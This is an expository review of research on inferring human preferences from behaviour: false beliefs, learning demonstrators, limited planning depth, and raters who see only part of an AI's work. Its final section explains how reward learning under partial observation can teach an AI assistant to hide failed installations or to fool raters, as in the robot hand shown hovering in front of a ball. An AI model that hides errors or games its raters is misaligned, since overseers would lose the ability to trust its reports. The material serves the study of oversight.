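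The diner's beliefs are probabilities, such as a 90% chance that the noodle shop is open, and she revises them when she sees the shop. Whether the shop is open is part of the world's state, not its dynamics, but a false belief about either gives her the wrong Q. If she wrongly thinks the shop is open, she walks there, finds it closed and goes elsewhere, and the observer sees the detour. If she wrongly thinks it is closed, she never goes near it, like the woman who believes the courtyard door is locked.

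The observer jointly infers the diner's rewards, her beliefs, her impatience k, how noisily she chooses and whether she foresees temptation. It starts with all values in a range equally likely and works through the combinations. Suppose she takes the long way to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. She may be avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles. She probably values noodles highly if she believed the shop was open, but her route is no evidence about noodles if she knew it was closed.

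### How people explained the same walks

Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the walks in their own words. Thirty-one people saw the naive walk and 40 saw the sophisticated one, and neither group was told what the diner knew. They explained the walks by false beliefs or plain preferences more often than by temptation. One wrote that the diner didn't know there was a closer donut store, and another wrote that he was heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. These answers suggest that people often think of ignorance without a hint, a question the bakery mazes had left open.

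The model also favoured false beliefs and preferences over temptation. For each walk, its top three explanations out of four were the same three that people rated highest, which would happen by chance one time in four. Temptation scored low in the model because it explains the walks only for a narrow range of rewards, as in the example above. Giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, was rated the best explanation by another 120 people, who knew that the diner had accurate information and who had seen her choose the café twice before.

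In the last experiment, 50 people saw a diner go to the donut store twice and the café once, then said which they thought she preferred. The model gave a 59% chance that she preferred the café, and 54% of the participants chose it. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but it is only 27 of 50 people, about what guessing would produce. They give a margin of error of 7 points, although the usual 95% margin for 50 people is about 14. The result shows that many people don't simply count visits, but it is much weaker evidence that people inferred the diner's real preference despite her visits to the donut store.

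Human judgment is also a questionable standard, because only the person who programmed a simulated diner knows what she "really" prefers, and people may make the same mistakes as the model about real diners. Evans and colleagues say that finding an alternative standard is a priority.

### Learning beliefs from goals the observer knows

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied false beliefs about dynamics, such as what a game's controls do. People tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they predict how objects move. A player who does this may keep overshooting, even though the same steering would work well in a game without inertia.

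A recording of what happens after each key press shows only the true dynamics, so an observer can't discover her beliefs from it. Reddy and colleagues therefore have the observer watch her pursue known goals. For any candidate internal dynamics T̃, the observer can work out the Q values of someone who has one of those goals and believes T̃. The noisy-rational formula turns those Q values into a probability for each key. The observer then looks for the T̃ under which the keys she pressed are most probable.

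To avoid solving the whole task again for every candidate, the program adjusts its estimates of Q and T̃ together. It pays a penalty whenever Q differs from what T̃ implies:

cost = −Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ (Q(s, a) − the value T̃ implies)²

The first sum covers the keys she pressed, and the second covers a sample of situations and actions. The constant ρ sets how strictly Q must agree with T̃.

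Once the observer has T̃, it can infer her rewards in tasks where it doesn't know her goal, assuming that she uses the same picture in every task. A false belief would carry over from one task to another. But a simplified picture, which Reddy and colleagues mention as another possible source of wrong dynamics, might change with her goal.

### Why one goal is not enough

If the observer watches a player pursue only one goal, it can explain almost anything she does by assuming she expected to reach that goal at once. Reddy and colleagues describe internal dynamics, meaning her beliefs about what her actions do, in which every action leads straight to the target. That belief would make all her actions equally good, so a belief that only the keys she pressed lead there would fit even better, but neither explanation reflects what she really thinks.

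Such explanations are harder to sustain when there are more goals. One simulated task was a 7 × 7 grid with four keys, where any of the 49 squares could be the target. From a square near the middle, a player may press the same key for a dozen different targets. The key can't lead straight to all of them, so it has to lead somewhere that helps with most of them, such as the next square to the left. The estimated dynamics became more accurate as the number of goals increased.

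The other remedy is a prior that keeps T̃ close to the true dynamics. Under this prior, whenever she presses a key, she expects an outcome that some key could really produce from where she is. She can believe that the left key moves her down, but not that it carries her across the grid.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on simulated players whose keys were scrambled. The prior helped when a player confused the keys in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when her confusion varied from square to square. In a separate test with continuous motion, a simulated player believed that the arrow keys set her speed, when they really set her acceleration. The method correctly found that she ignored inertia.

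### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

In the computer game Lunar Lander, a player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to try to land a small spacecraft between two flags. The landing site could be in any of nine places. Twelve people practised for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it. The order varied between players.

Without help, the players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random versions of the game's physics, which differed in seven settings such as engine power and game speed, and looked for the versions in which the players' key presses made most sense. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings. The best-fitting version ran more slowly than the real game, with weaker forces and gentler motion.

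For each key press, the assistance program worked out where the lander would have gone next in this slower game, then chose the action in the real game that would bring the lander closest to that position. The program didn't need to know where the player was trying to land.

With this help, players succeeded far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The lander's average speed fell by 30%, and switches between actions rose from 18 to 84 a minute, which helped keep it steady. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

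In the study, a slower game explained the players' key presses better than the real game did, but that doesn't establish that they believed the game was slower. A player who knows the game's true speed but reacts late would also do better in a slower game, so the method would attribute a belief in slower physics to her too. The fitted physics was the same for each player as for the earlier players, which is consistent with either a shared misconception or a shared limit on reaction time. Asking players to predict where the lander will be in a second, without steering it, would help distinguish these two explanations.

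The success of the assistance doesn't settle the matter either. The study compared it only with no assistance, and a program that makes a difficult game easier might help players whatever they believe. Players rated their intuitive understanding of the physics at 4.58 out of 7 without help and 6 with it.

### Recovering rewards from scrambled keys

The researchers already knew the twelve players' goal in Lunar Lander, so that experiment didn't test whether the method recovers unknown rewards. Reddy and colleagues tested that in simulation, on the grid with scrambled keys. Suppose a player wants to reach a square above her and presses a key that she thinks moves her up but that actually moves her left. An observer who assumes that she knows the keys concludes that she wants something on the left.

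The researchers scored each observer by computing the best policy for its inferred rewards and measuring how much true reward that policy earned. Standard IRL, which assumed the player knew the true dynamics, failed to learn her rewards. The same IRL program succeeded when given the internal dynamics learned from her behaviour on known goals.

They also tried estimating rewards and internal dynamics together, by adapting a method from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016). It did better than chance but much worse than their two-stage method, which learns the dynamics first. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem on why beliefs and goals are hard to infer together gives some reason to expect this. The two-stage method also had a large advantage because it was first trained on play with known goals, so the comparison is best read as a measure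 of how much known goals help. Reddy and colleagues write that their method could in principle work without known goals, but that learning the right dynamics then usually proves too difficult.

The original 2016 method instead assumed that the demonstrator's beliefs were correct and used her choices as extra evidence about the true dynamics, which helps when recordings are scarce. If an expert never takes a certain turning, for example, it probably leads somewhere bad. A program that reasons this way would draw the wrong conclusions from the woman who avoids the courtyard door, both about the door and about her taste in coffee.

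False beliefs can also distort the feedback people give on another agent's behaviour. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) consider a person who gives feedback on a robot while holding biased beliefs about how its actions work. A program that interprets her feedback without accounting for these beliefs can infer the wrong goal for the robot.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

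Reddy and colleagues assume that a player's beliefs stay the same while the observer watches. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators whose beliefs improve with practice. Each demonstrator starts with an estimate of zero for the Q of every action in every state, picks actions by applying the noisy-rational formula to her current estimates, and revises the estimates after each attempt.

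To interpret a learner's behaviour, the observer has to track what she learns from each attempt. For each candidate reward function, it works out how rewarding her first attempt would have been, how she would have revised her estimates, and how likely she would then have been to make her second attempt. It repeats this for every later attempt.

A learner can reveal more about her tastes than someone who already knows the task. In an example from Giles and Chan, a person presses one of two buttons, one of which usually gives an apple and the other a banana. Suppose the fruit she likes is worth 1 to her, the other is worth −1, and β is 1. Someone who already knows the task knows how reliable the buttons are. A learner knows nothing about them at first, so her first press gives no evidence of her taste, but she then assumes that the button she pressed will always give the same fruit.

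| How often a button gives its usual fruit | Settled demonstrator presses the button for her favourite | Learner presses the same button again after getting her favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 73% |
| 60% | 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% |

When the buttons make no difference, the settled demonstrator has no reason to prefer one, so the observer learns nothing about her taste. The learner doesn't know that the buttons make no difference, so she tends to press the same button again if she likes the apple she got and to switch if she doesn't. Her false belief therefore lets the observer infer her preference from her choices.

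The observer gets this benefit only if it knows that she is learning. Giles and Chan tested what happens when the observer is wrong about this, using a 5 × 5 grid with a hole and two places that gave rewards. The observer started with 25 equally likely reward functions, so the true one had a probability of 4%. When the observer assumed that a learner was not learning, that probability had barely risen after 181 attempts. The observer did about as badly when it assumed that a demonstrator was learning and she was not.

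In both cases, the early attempts misled the observer most. A beginner's exploratory moves look like informed choices to an observer who thinks the beginner already knows the grid. As the beginner learns, her behaviour approaches what the observer expects, and each new attempt becomes more informative. But the observer multiplies the evidence from all the attempts, so the misleading early ones still affect the conclusion. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before researchers start recording them.

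Getting the details of the learning process wrong did less harm. In one set of simulations, the learner's method was halfway between trusting the final outcome of an attempt and trusting her own estimates along the way. The observer still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% for most of the range of methods it might have assumed. As in *Human irrationality*, knowing the type of error brought much of the benefit. This is encouraging for work with real people, since an observer could hardly know exactly how they learn, but all these demonstrators were simulated.

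Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, proved what an observer can and can't learn from such people in general. They first consider a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss from not always choosing the best action shrinks towards zero. By assuming that she prefers whatever she did last time, the observer can choose the best action almost as well as she does. But the observer can't generally learn how much she prefers that action to the others. For example, a diner who orders soup every night has no regret whether she loves soup or likes everything on the menu equally.

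The observer can learn more from a noisy learner, who sometimes picks each of the other options. Suppose that over many dinners she orders soup 60% of the time, salad 30% and pasta 10%. With β at 1, the observer takes the logarithm of each share and subtracts their average, which gives rewards of 0.83 for soup, 0.14 for salad and −0.96 for pasta. Early orders, which she made before she knew the menu, distort these figures, but their influence fades. If her own errors shrink fast enough, the observer's average error also approaches zero. (When her choices affect what happens next, the result applies to Q, which still mixes her rewards with the dynamics.)

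These guarantees depend on experience correcting the learner's beliefs. The woman who thinks the courtyard door is locked goes to café A every day and never tries the door, so she never learns that it is unlocked. If she would have preferred B, her average loss stays the same, so she is not a no-regret learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the study of people with more realistic mental limits to later work.

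### Fitting rewards and beliefs to the same behaviour

Often nobody can supply tasks with known goals, and then the observer has to estimate rewards and beliefs from the same recordings. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add an assumption about how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs are. Apart from a constant, the observer scores each combination of R and T̃ by

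Σ log π(a | s, R, T̃) + λ Σ log T̃(s' | s, a)

The first sum is larger when the combination explains her actions better. The second is larger when T̃ gives a higher probability to what happened after each action. The weight λ sets how well informed the observer assumes she is, and when λ is zero, the observer allows that she could believe anything.

Suppose a driver crosses a patch of ice ten times and slides on four of them. She may be in a great hurry, or she may believe that she will slide only 5% of the time. If λ is 1, the second sum makes that belief about 260 times less plausible than a belief in the true rate of 40%. If λ is 0.1, it is only 1.7 times less plausible, and the observer's explanation of her driving depends mostly on the first sum. Wei and colleagues note that without a restriction like this, an observer can't separate high rewards from overoptimistic beliefs, and they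 say that theirs helps to some extent.

It can't help with the courtyard door, because the second sum includes only actions the demonstrator took. If she never pushes the door, her belief about it adds no penalty at any λ. An observer most needs to know whether she has wrongly ruled out an option, and the recordings contain no direct evidence of that.

Wei and colleagues mainly wanted to train machines to perform well from limited recordings. When λ is large, their method assumes the worst about situations that the recordings don't cover, which keeps the trained program from relying on its own guesses there. The method outperformed leading methods on simulated robots, but it did so by assuming that the demonstrator knew the dynamics very well. The result is therefore little evidence that joint estimation can recover false beliefs.

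Rawat and Rust point out that researchers can learn more by experimentally changing people's environments and watching how their behaviour changes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the observer choose the dynamics under which an expert demonstrates a task, so that the observer needs as few demonstrations as possible to learn rewards that remain valid under other dynamics. Earlier results had shown that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to learn such rewards. Reddy and colleagues instead kept the dynamics the same and changed the goals. The active method needs an expert who understands each new set of dynamics. A person who brought her old beliefs into a changed environment would have to learn again, and her first attempts could mislead the observer.

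*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns from data how behaviour relates to rewards, without an explicit theory of people's errors. The data must come from people whose rewards are already known, as in the first stage of the Lunar Lander method. *AutoToM* (2025) keeps the explicit reasoning about beliefs and goals that Evans and colleagues used, but automates the design of the model. For each question about what someone thinks or wants, the program proposes which mental states to include and revises them as it goes. It could therefore include a false belief that no researcher had listed in advance, which the diner model couldn't.

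An observer may also be able to make useful predictions without working out what the demonstrator believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI system might take in a new situation, given all the pictures of the world that fit its past behaviour. This approach would leave open whether the woman at café A dislikes B or doesn't know about the door. If someone propped the door open, the observer would have to allow for her going to either café.

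## Pedestrians and drivers who plan only a few steps ahead

A person can have an accurate picture of every door and obstacle on her way and still choose badly because she doesn't think the walk through to the end. Her reward function R and dynamics T are right, but her Q values are wrong because she stops adding up rewards after a few steps. This explanation is the main rival to the view that systematic errors come from a simplified or mistaken picture of the world.

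The number of steps she adds up is her *planning depth*, h. For everything later she relies on a rough estimate:

Q_h = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹ rₕ₋₁ + γʰ V̂(sₕ)

Here r₀ is the reward of her next step, and V̂(sₕ) is her estimate of how good her position will be after h steps.

Shallow planning differs from the impatience of the diners who gave in to donuts, because a large enough later reward can still sway an impatient person. If she halves the weight of rewards and penalties with every step, a fine of 5,000 points ten steps away counts for about 5 points now. A person who looks only three steps ahead ignores the fine, however large it is, if her rough estimate of what comes later leaves it out. An observer has reason to distinguish the two because impatience, unlike shallow planning, may be part of what a person values.

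### Roadworks on the short street

Suppose a woman can reach a café by a short street of eight steps or a long one of ten. Roadworks block the sixth step of the short street, and she knows this because she walked past them yesterday. If she plans three steps ahead and judges the rest of each route by its length, she takes the short street, because her planning stops before it reaches the roadworks. She also takes it if she plans the whole walk but leaves the roadworks out of her construal.

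Suppose she walks five steps, meets the barrier, goes back and takes the long street. She has walked twenty steps instead of ten. An observer who assumes that she took everything into account when she planned has to conclude that she is very careless, or that a stroll up the short street is worth at least ten extra steps to her.

A shallow planner overlooks whatever is far away, while a woman who leaves out roadworks overlooks them wherever they are. Their choices differ if the roadworks move, or if something else blocks the street:

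| What blocks the short street | Plans three steps ahead | Plans the whole walk but leaves out roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks at the sixth step | Short street | Short street |
| Roadworks at the second step | Long street | Short street |
| A locked gate at the sixth step | Short street | Long street |

The right-hand column describes someone like the drivers in attention-aware inverse planning, who tend to overlook one type of object. The two women may also behave differently on the first morning. If the shallow planner plans again as she walks, she can turn round after three steps, when the roadworks come within her planning range, whereas the other woman turns round only when the barrier stops her. On a real street both would probably see the roadworks in advance, and this difference would disappear.

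Participants in the maze experiments remembered critical obstacles well even when these were far from their route, which gives some reason to doubt that people simply overlook whatever is far away. But the participants could see the whole maze and had time to study it, unlike people in traffic.

### Searching until the budget runs out

Earlier models of shallow planning limit how much the person can search. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, describe someone who imagines a random number of possible situations, acts on the most promising partial plan, and plans again when it runs out. In one of their games, players try to reach a gem by collecting keys, each of which opens one door. A player who wants the blue gem uses her only key on the nearest door, without realising that she needs two keys. She can no longer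 reach the gem, but the program still infers that she wanted it.

The program's inferences over ten such games correlated at 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.51 for a model that assumed noisy rationality. That model did badly when a player turned back to fetch a key she had missed, because it treated turning back as a random slip and kept inferring that she wanted the wrong gem. Only eight people took part, so the exact correlations are unreliable.

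Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer a person's planning budget together with their goals. They illustrate the problem with a walker who prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the path to the orange star is harder to find, though no longer than before, she goes to the blue star instead. No reward function makes all her choices optimal, but a limit on how far she looks ahead explains them.

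Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated maze walkers who looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead. It predicted 44% of the walkers' next moves, while a noisy-rational model predicted 20%. It also recovered the walkers' planning depths almost perfectly, so they attributed its remaining mistakes to the rewards it had inferred. The method could still infer the wrong values even when it had the right depth and the walkers planned exactly as it assumed.

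For human chess players, whose goal is known, the method predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best competing method. It inferred larger budgets for stronger players and for games that allowed more time per move, so the budgets seem to measure how much people search.

### 110 million trips on Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning.

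In the model that did best, a traveller weighs up all possible routes over the next ten road segments, with some noise, and beyond that considers only the best route to her destination. This ten-segment *horizon* limits how many alternatives she considers, not how far ahead she plans, because her plan always reaches the destination. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may do something similar, considering every route nearby and approximating the rest.

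The program built by Barnes and colleagues predicted the driver's exact route on 49.6% of car trips worldwide. The fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns, matched on 42.8%, so they report a relative improvement of about 16%. For mopeds and scooters, which they could test only in some cities, the improvement was 24%.

The limited horizon accounts for very little of this improvement. In nine test cities, the hand-tuned method matched 42.7% of car trips. Inverse reinforcement learning with an unlimited horizon matched 50.1%, and the ten-segment version with the same kind of reward function matched 50.3%. That 0.2-point difference is about 3% of the total improvement for cars, and the same calculation gives about 7% for mopeds and scooters. The main advantage of the limited horizon was that the program trained 70% faster.

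Most of the improvement came from a more detailed reward function, with up to 360 million adjustable numbers, including one for each road segment. With so many numbers, the reward function can compensate for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The program corrected its routes by attaching a large reward to the gated stretch. This improved the directions but misrepresented what drivers value. They had no special liking for that stretch and simply knew that they could drive through. Here the observer thought the way was shut, whereas in the courtyard example the person being observed did.

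### A planning depth for each moment

The Google Maps model uses the same planning horizon for every person in every location. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the horizon change from moment to moment and tested this on people playing two computer games.

In one game, 52 people had 30 seconds to walk across a series of busy roads. They earned points for progress and for finishing early, and lost up to 1,000 if a car hit them. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway until they crashed, ran out of fuel or had overtaken every other car, and they scored more the faster they went. Nearly three-quarters of the drives ended in a crash.

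For each participant, the program learns one reward function and four policies that pursue it. The policies plan 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps ahead for pedestrians, and 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) ahead for drivers. The program trains a classifier to distinguish the participant's moves from the policies' moves, which also adjusts the reward function to favour what the participant did. It then trains the policies with the new reward function and repeats the cycle.

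After this, Kim and colleagues freeze the reward function and the policies, and fit a rule that gives each depth a probability in each situation:

π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) π_h(a | s)

The sum runs over the four depths. If the rule assigns most of the probability to a depth of 2 when a car is close, the model predicts that the pedestrian will then act much as the shallowest policy would.

Each of these policies also takes account of rewards beyond its depth, by learning an estimate of them like V̂ above. Kim and colleagues note that if the estimates were perfect, the depth would on average make no difference to how a policy rates its actions. The depth therefore reflects how much a policy relied on rewards it had actually collected and how much on its own estimates, which is a looser idea than a fixed limit on how many steps ahead a person can think.

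### Where the better predictions came from

Kim and colleagues tested the models on road layouts and traffic not used in training. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the participant's.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, unlimited depth | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One policy, limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Four depths, same weights for a whole round | 61.7% | 67.5% |
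| Four depths, weights set by the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting a single policy's depth accounts for about three-fifths of the total gain for pedestrians, but little more than a quarter for drivers. The rest comes from mixing policies. A mixture may predict better even if its policies differ in something other than depth, because their mistakes partly cancel out and because Kim and colleagues fitted the final weights directly to people's moves. None of the reward-learning models they compared mixes several policies of unlimited depth, so it isn't clear how much of the gain from mixing depends on how far ahead the policies plan.

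Participants on the highway did nothing on 79.4% of steps, so a program that always predicted "no action" would have predicted their actions more accurately than every model that learned a reward function, even though it would drive badly. The pedestrian game gives better evidence for the new model. When the models played the game themselves, the new model waited less often than people did by 4.9 percentage points, compared with 15.5 for the model with unlimited planning depth.

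### Links to anxiety and impulsivity

If the fitted depths measure foresight, they might be related to personality. More anxious pedestrians varied their depth less from one situation to another, with a correlation of −0.295 (p = 0.033). The correlation shrank to −0.225 (p = 0.108) when Kim and colleagues controlled for people's scores. They also simulated participants whose depth didn't respond to the situation, and still found a correlation of −0.24. The link may therefore reflect which depths anxious people use overall rather than how they adapt.

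The researchers compared people's impulsivity with how much their planning depth changed near a car. On average, pedestrians planned fewer steps ahead near a car, and drivers planned more. More impulsive people tended to shift more in the direction that was usual for their game. Among drivers, the correlation was 0.290 (p = 0.048), or 0.423 (p = 0.003) after accounting for their scores. The correlations among pedestrians were weaker and not statistically significant.

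The measure behind the drivers' result is unreliable, though the result looks strong. When Kim and colleagues retrained the model on the same drivers, the new depth shifts correlated with the old ones at only about 0.2. Another group of drivers would have to show the same link before anyone could rely on it.

### Whether the inferred values changed

Better predictions don't help an observer learn what people value unless the inferred reward function also improves. Here, assuming limited rather than unlimited planning depth hardly changed the inferred rewards, which correlated at 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Training the same model twice gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.87 for drivers, so changing the assumed depth made no more difference than retraining for drivers and slightly more for pedestrians.

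Both reward functions also distinguish waiting out of caution from wanting to stand still. Kim and colleagues divided the game into ten kinds of situation, based on whether the player was on a road and how close the nearest car was. In six of them, participants waited more often than they stepped forward, but both reward functions favoured stepping forward in all ten.

The study had little chance of finding a large difference, so this result is only weak evidence that an observer can misjudge how far people look ahead and still infer much the same values. The researchers fitted the rule that sets the depth by the situation after they had learned the reward function, so the rule couldn't affect it. During training, both methods also received a fixed penalty for collisions on top of the reward they were learning, so they treated the most serious outcome alike from the start.

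Agreement between the two reward functions doesn't show that either is right. Kim and colleagues use theirs to summarise how a participant behaves in one environment, not to predict behaviour under other dynamics. A high overall correlation can also hide a disagreement that matters. If two observers of the woman who walks into the roadworks disagreed about only one street in the city, their reward functions would correlate almost perfectly. Researchers could learn more by placing something participants are already known to prefer at the end of a route that takes more planning to find, then checking which method still recovers that preference.

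## Raters who see only part of what an AI did

A person who compares two finished pieces of work doesn't have to plan, so it doesn't matter how far ahead she thinks. But she does have to know what she is comparing, and an AI assistant may run commands and edit files that she never sees. Her judgment depends on her picture of what the assistant did, much as a person's plan depends on her construal.

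Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a 2017 case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched videos of it. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding the ball and approved. An observer who took their approval at face value would conclude that they liked to see a hand hovering in front of a ball, while one who knew what they believed could conclude that they liked to see the ball grasped.

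### From comparisons to rewards

The standard way to turn comparisons into a reward function is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the noisy-rational formula with two options. If G(A) is the total reward of a sequence of events A, the model gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (G(A) − G(B))))

A computer then looks for the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable. Suppose β is 1 and raters prefer A to B 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so G(A) must exceed G(B) by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. If they also prefer B to C 80% of the time, G(A) is about 2.8 higher than G(C), and the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 94% of the time. For a chatbot, G is usually a score for a whole answer, and the company trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

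Joar Skalse and others proved in 2023 that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine G exactly, apart from a constant added to the value of every sequence. The constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best. But in the proof, G(A) is the value of what really happened in A, so the result applies only if the rater saw everything that matters to her.

The data offer little help in checking this. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they typically include the prompts, the answers, the rater's choice and often when she made it, but not what she read or noticed. The standard way of fitting a model to the data treats disagreement between raters as noise around a fixed preference.

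### Rewarding what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, add the rater's beliefs to the model. Suppose she sees only some observations o, such as a log file, and not the full sequence of events s. She considers what may have happened, gives each possibility a probability B(s | o), and values the log at the average:

apparent value of o = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

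She then chooses between two logs by the Bradley-Terry formula, using their apparent values in place of G. An observer who applies the standard fit to her answers will learn these apparent values and mistake them for the real ones, and an AI trained on the result will do whatever looks best to her.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to the behaviour that is actually best for the rater. In *deceptive inflation*, the AI's work looks better to the rater than the best behaviour would, and on average she overestimates it by more. In *overjustification*, she underestimates the AI's work by less than she would underestimate the best behaviour, but the work is worth less. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work she did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

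They prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, and the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, the AI must show at least one of these faults. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything, since training on apparent values is enough to produce the fault.

### An installation that fails silently

In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point to the rater, and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses 1 more in the version used here.

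Once the drivers are installed, the assistant can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try with error messages switched off. If an attempt fails with the messages off, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the drivers. Suppose a rater values stopping at 1, an open failure at −4, and a hidden failure at −5. If she sees this log and thinks there is a 50% chance that an attempt failed, she rates it −2, the average of 1 and −5. She therefore rates the hidden failure 2 points above an open one, although by her own values it is 1 point worse.

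The table shows the average value of each option in two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time. In the second, it installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure.

| After installing the drivers | Real value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Real value, 10% success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
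| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The first case leads to deceptive inflation, in which the assistant learns to hide its errors when it should try openly. The second leads to overjustification. The assistant should stop, but stopping looks so suspicious that it learns to attempt an installation that fails nine times in ten, just to show that it has nothing to hide.

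With these rewards, hiding failures benefits the assistant unless the rater is at least 83% sure that a short log hides one. When Lang and colleagues trained reward models on simulated raters' answers, the assistant switched between hiding and not hiding failures at the calculated threshold.

A rater who knew that the assistant always tried to install CUDA with the messages off would know that every short log meant a failure, so she would value hiding correctly, at 3 points. Lang and colleagues show more generally that an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the AI behaves would not be misled. They call that case unrealistic, and it would be especially hard to achieve during training, when the AI's behaviour keeps changing.

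### What an observer can recover by knowing her beliefs

Suppose the observer knows the probabilities that the rater gives to every explanation of every log. It can then look for a G that explains her answers given those beliefs. This still may not single out the right one. If G′ is a change to the total rewards for which

Σ B(s | o) G′(s) = 0 for every o she could see,

then G and G + G′ lead to exactly the same answers. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the *ambiguity*, counting only those that some reward function could produce. If the only such change is zero, her answers determine G apart from the usual constant.

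In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether the error messages were on or off, so the rater's answers still determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. Both are really worth 11 in total. But if she thinks they are equally likely, her answers would fit just as well with a value of 16 for success with the messages off and 6 with them on. An assistant trained on those values would switch the messages off.

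In a second example, the assistant has installed Python and can now try to install NumPy, a Python package. A success is worth 5 points and a failure −1. By default the assistant logs only errors, so the rater can't tell a success from not trying. The assistant can instead produce a long log that proves a success, but the rater has to read it, which reduces the value of the success to 4 points. If half of all attempts succeed, an attempt with the default log is worth 2 points on average, an attempt with the long log 1.5, and not trying 0.

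Suppose the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success. She values silence at 0.5, so a quiet attempt looks worth −0.25 on average and the long log scores higher under the standard fit. (If she thought the chance was 90%, she would value silence at 4.5, and the assistant would learn to skip the installation and still get credit for it.) An observer who knows her beliefs can do better. The observer can tell from other logs that she values not trying at 0, so a quiet success must be worth 0.5 divided by 0.1, which is 5. The assistant then learns to install NumPy quietly.

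This correction works only if the observer's estimate of her belief is roughly right. If the observer thought she believed silence had a 13% chance of meaning success, it would value a quiet success at 3.8 points, less than the 4 points for a success with a long log, and the assistant would go back to producing long logs. The loss would be only half a point per attempt. This is consistent with a theorem by Lang and colleagues that, when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in G.

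The researchers tested the correction on four cases, two from each example, in which the standard fit had led to the wrong behaviour. When they included the rater's beliefs, the assistant learned the best behaviour in three cases, though in one of these the ambiguity remained and they attributed the success to luck. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding its errors.

### Beliefs about features

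A real log may have thousands of lines, and no rater assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Lang and Forré suggest that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether some code is simple or contains a security hole. A rater's belief is then a list of how strongly she thinks each feature is present, and her score is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much she likes or dislikes the feature.

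In one example, a rater judges pieces of code and overlooks a security hole in one of them. If she never notices a hole in any code she sees, her scores contain no information about how much she minds such holes. A reward function that treats security holes as a benefit would fit her scores perfectly, even if the observer knew exactly what she believed.

The situation changes if she also sees a piece of code with a hole that she does notice. Suppose working code is worth 2 to her and a hole lowers that value by 5. She scores the first piece 2, because she thinks it is safe, and the second −3. An observer who knows what she believed can attribute the 5-point difference to the hole and lower the first piece's score to −3. An observer who assumed that she had seen both holes would have to fit different scores to two equally flawed pieces. The best fit would be −0.5 for each, which makes a hole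 seem half as bad as it is to her.

Lang and Forré prove more generally that the rater's scores determine the rewards if some combination of her beliefs about what she sees can reproduce the real features of every possible sequence. She doesn't have to understand everything she sees, but for each kind of problem that can arise, she must sometimes think it is present. Similarly, the observer in the bakery mazes needed one maze in which the walker knew she had a choice.

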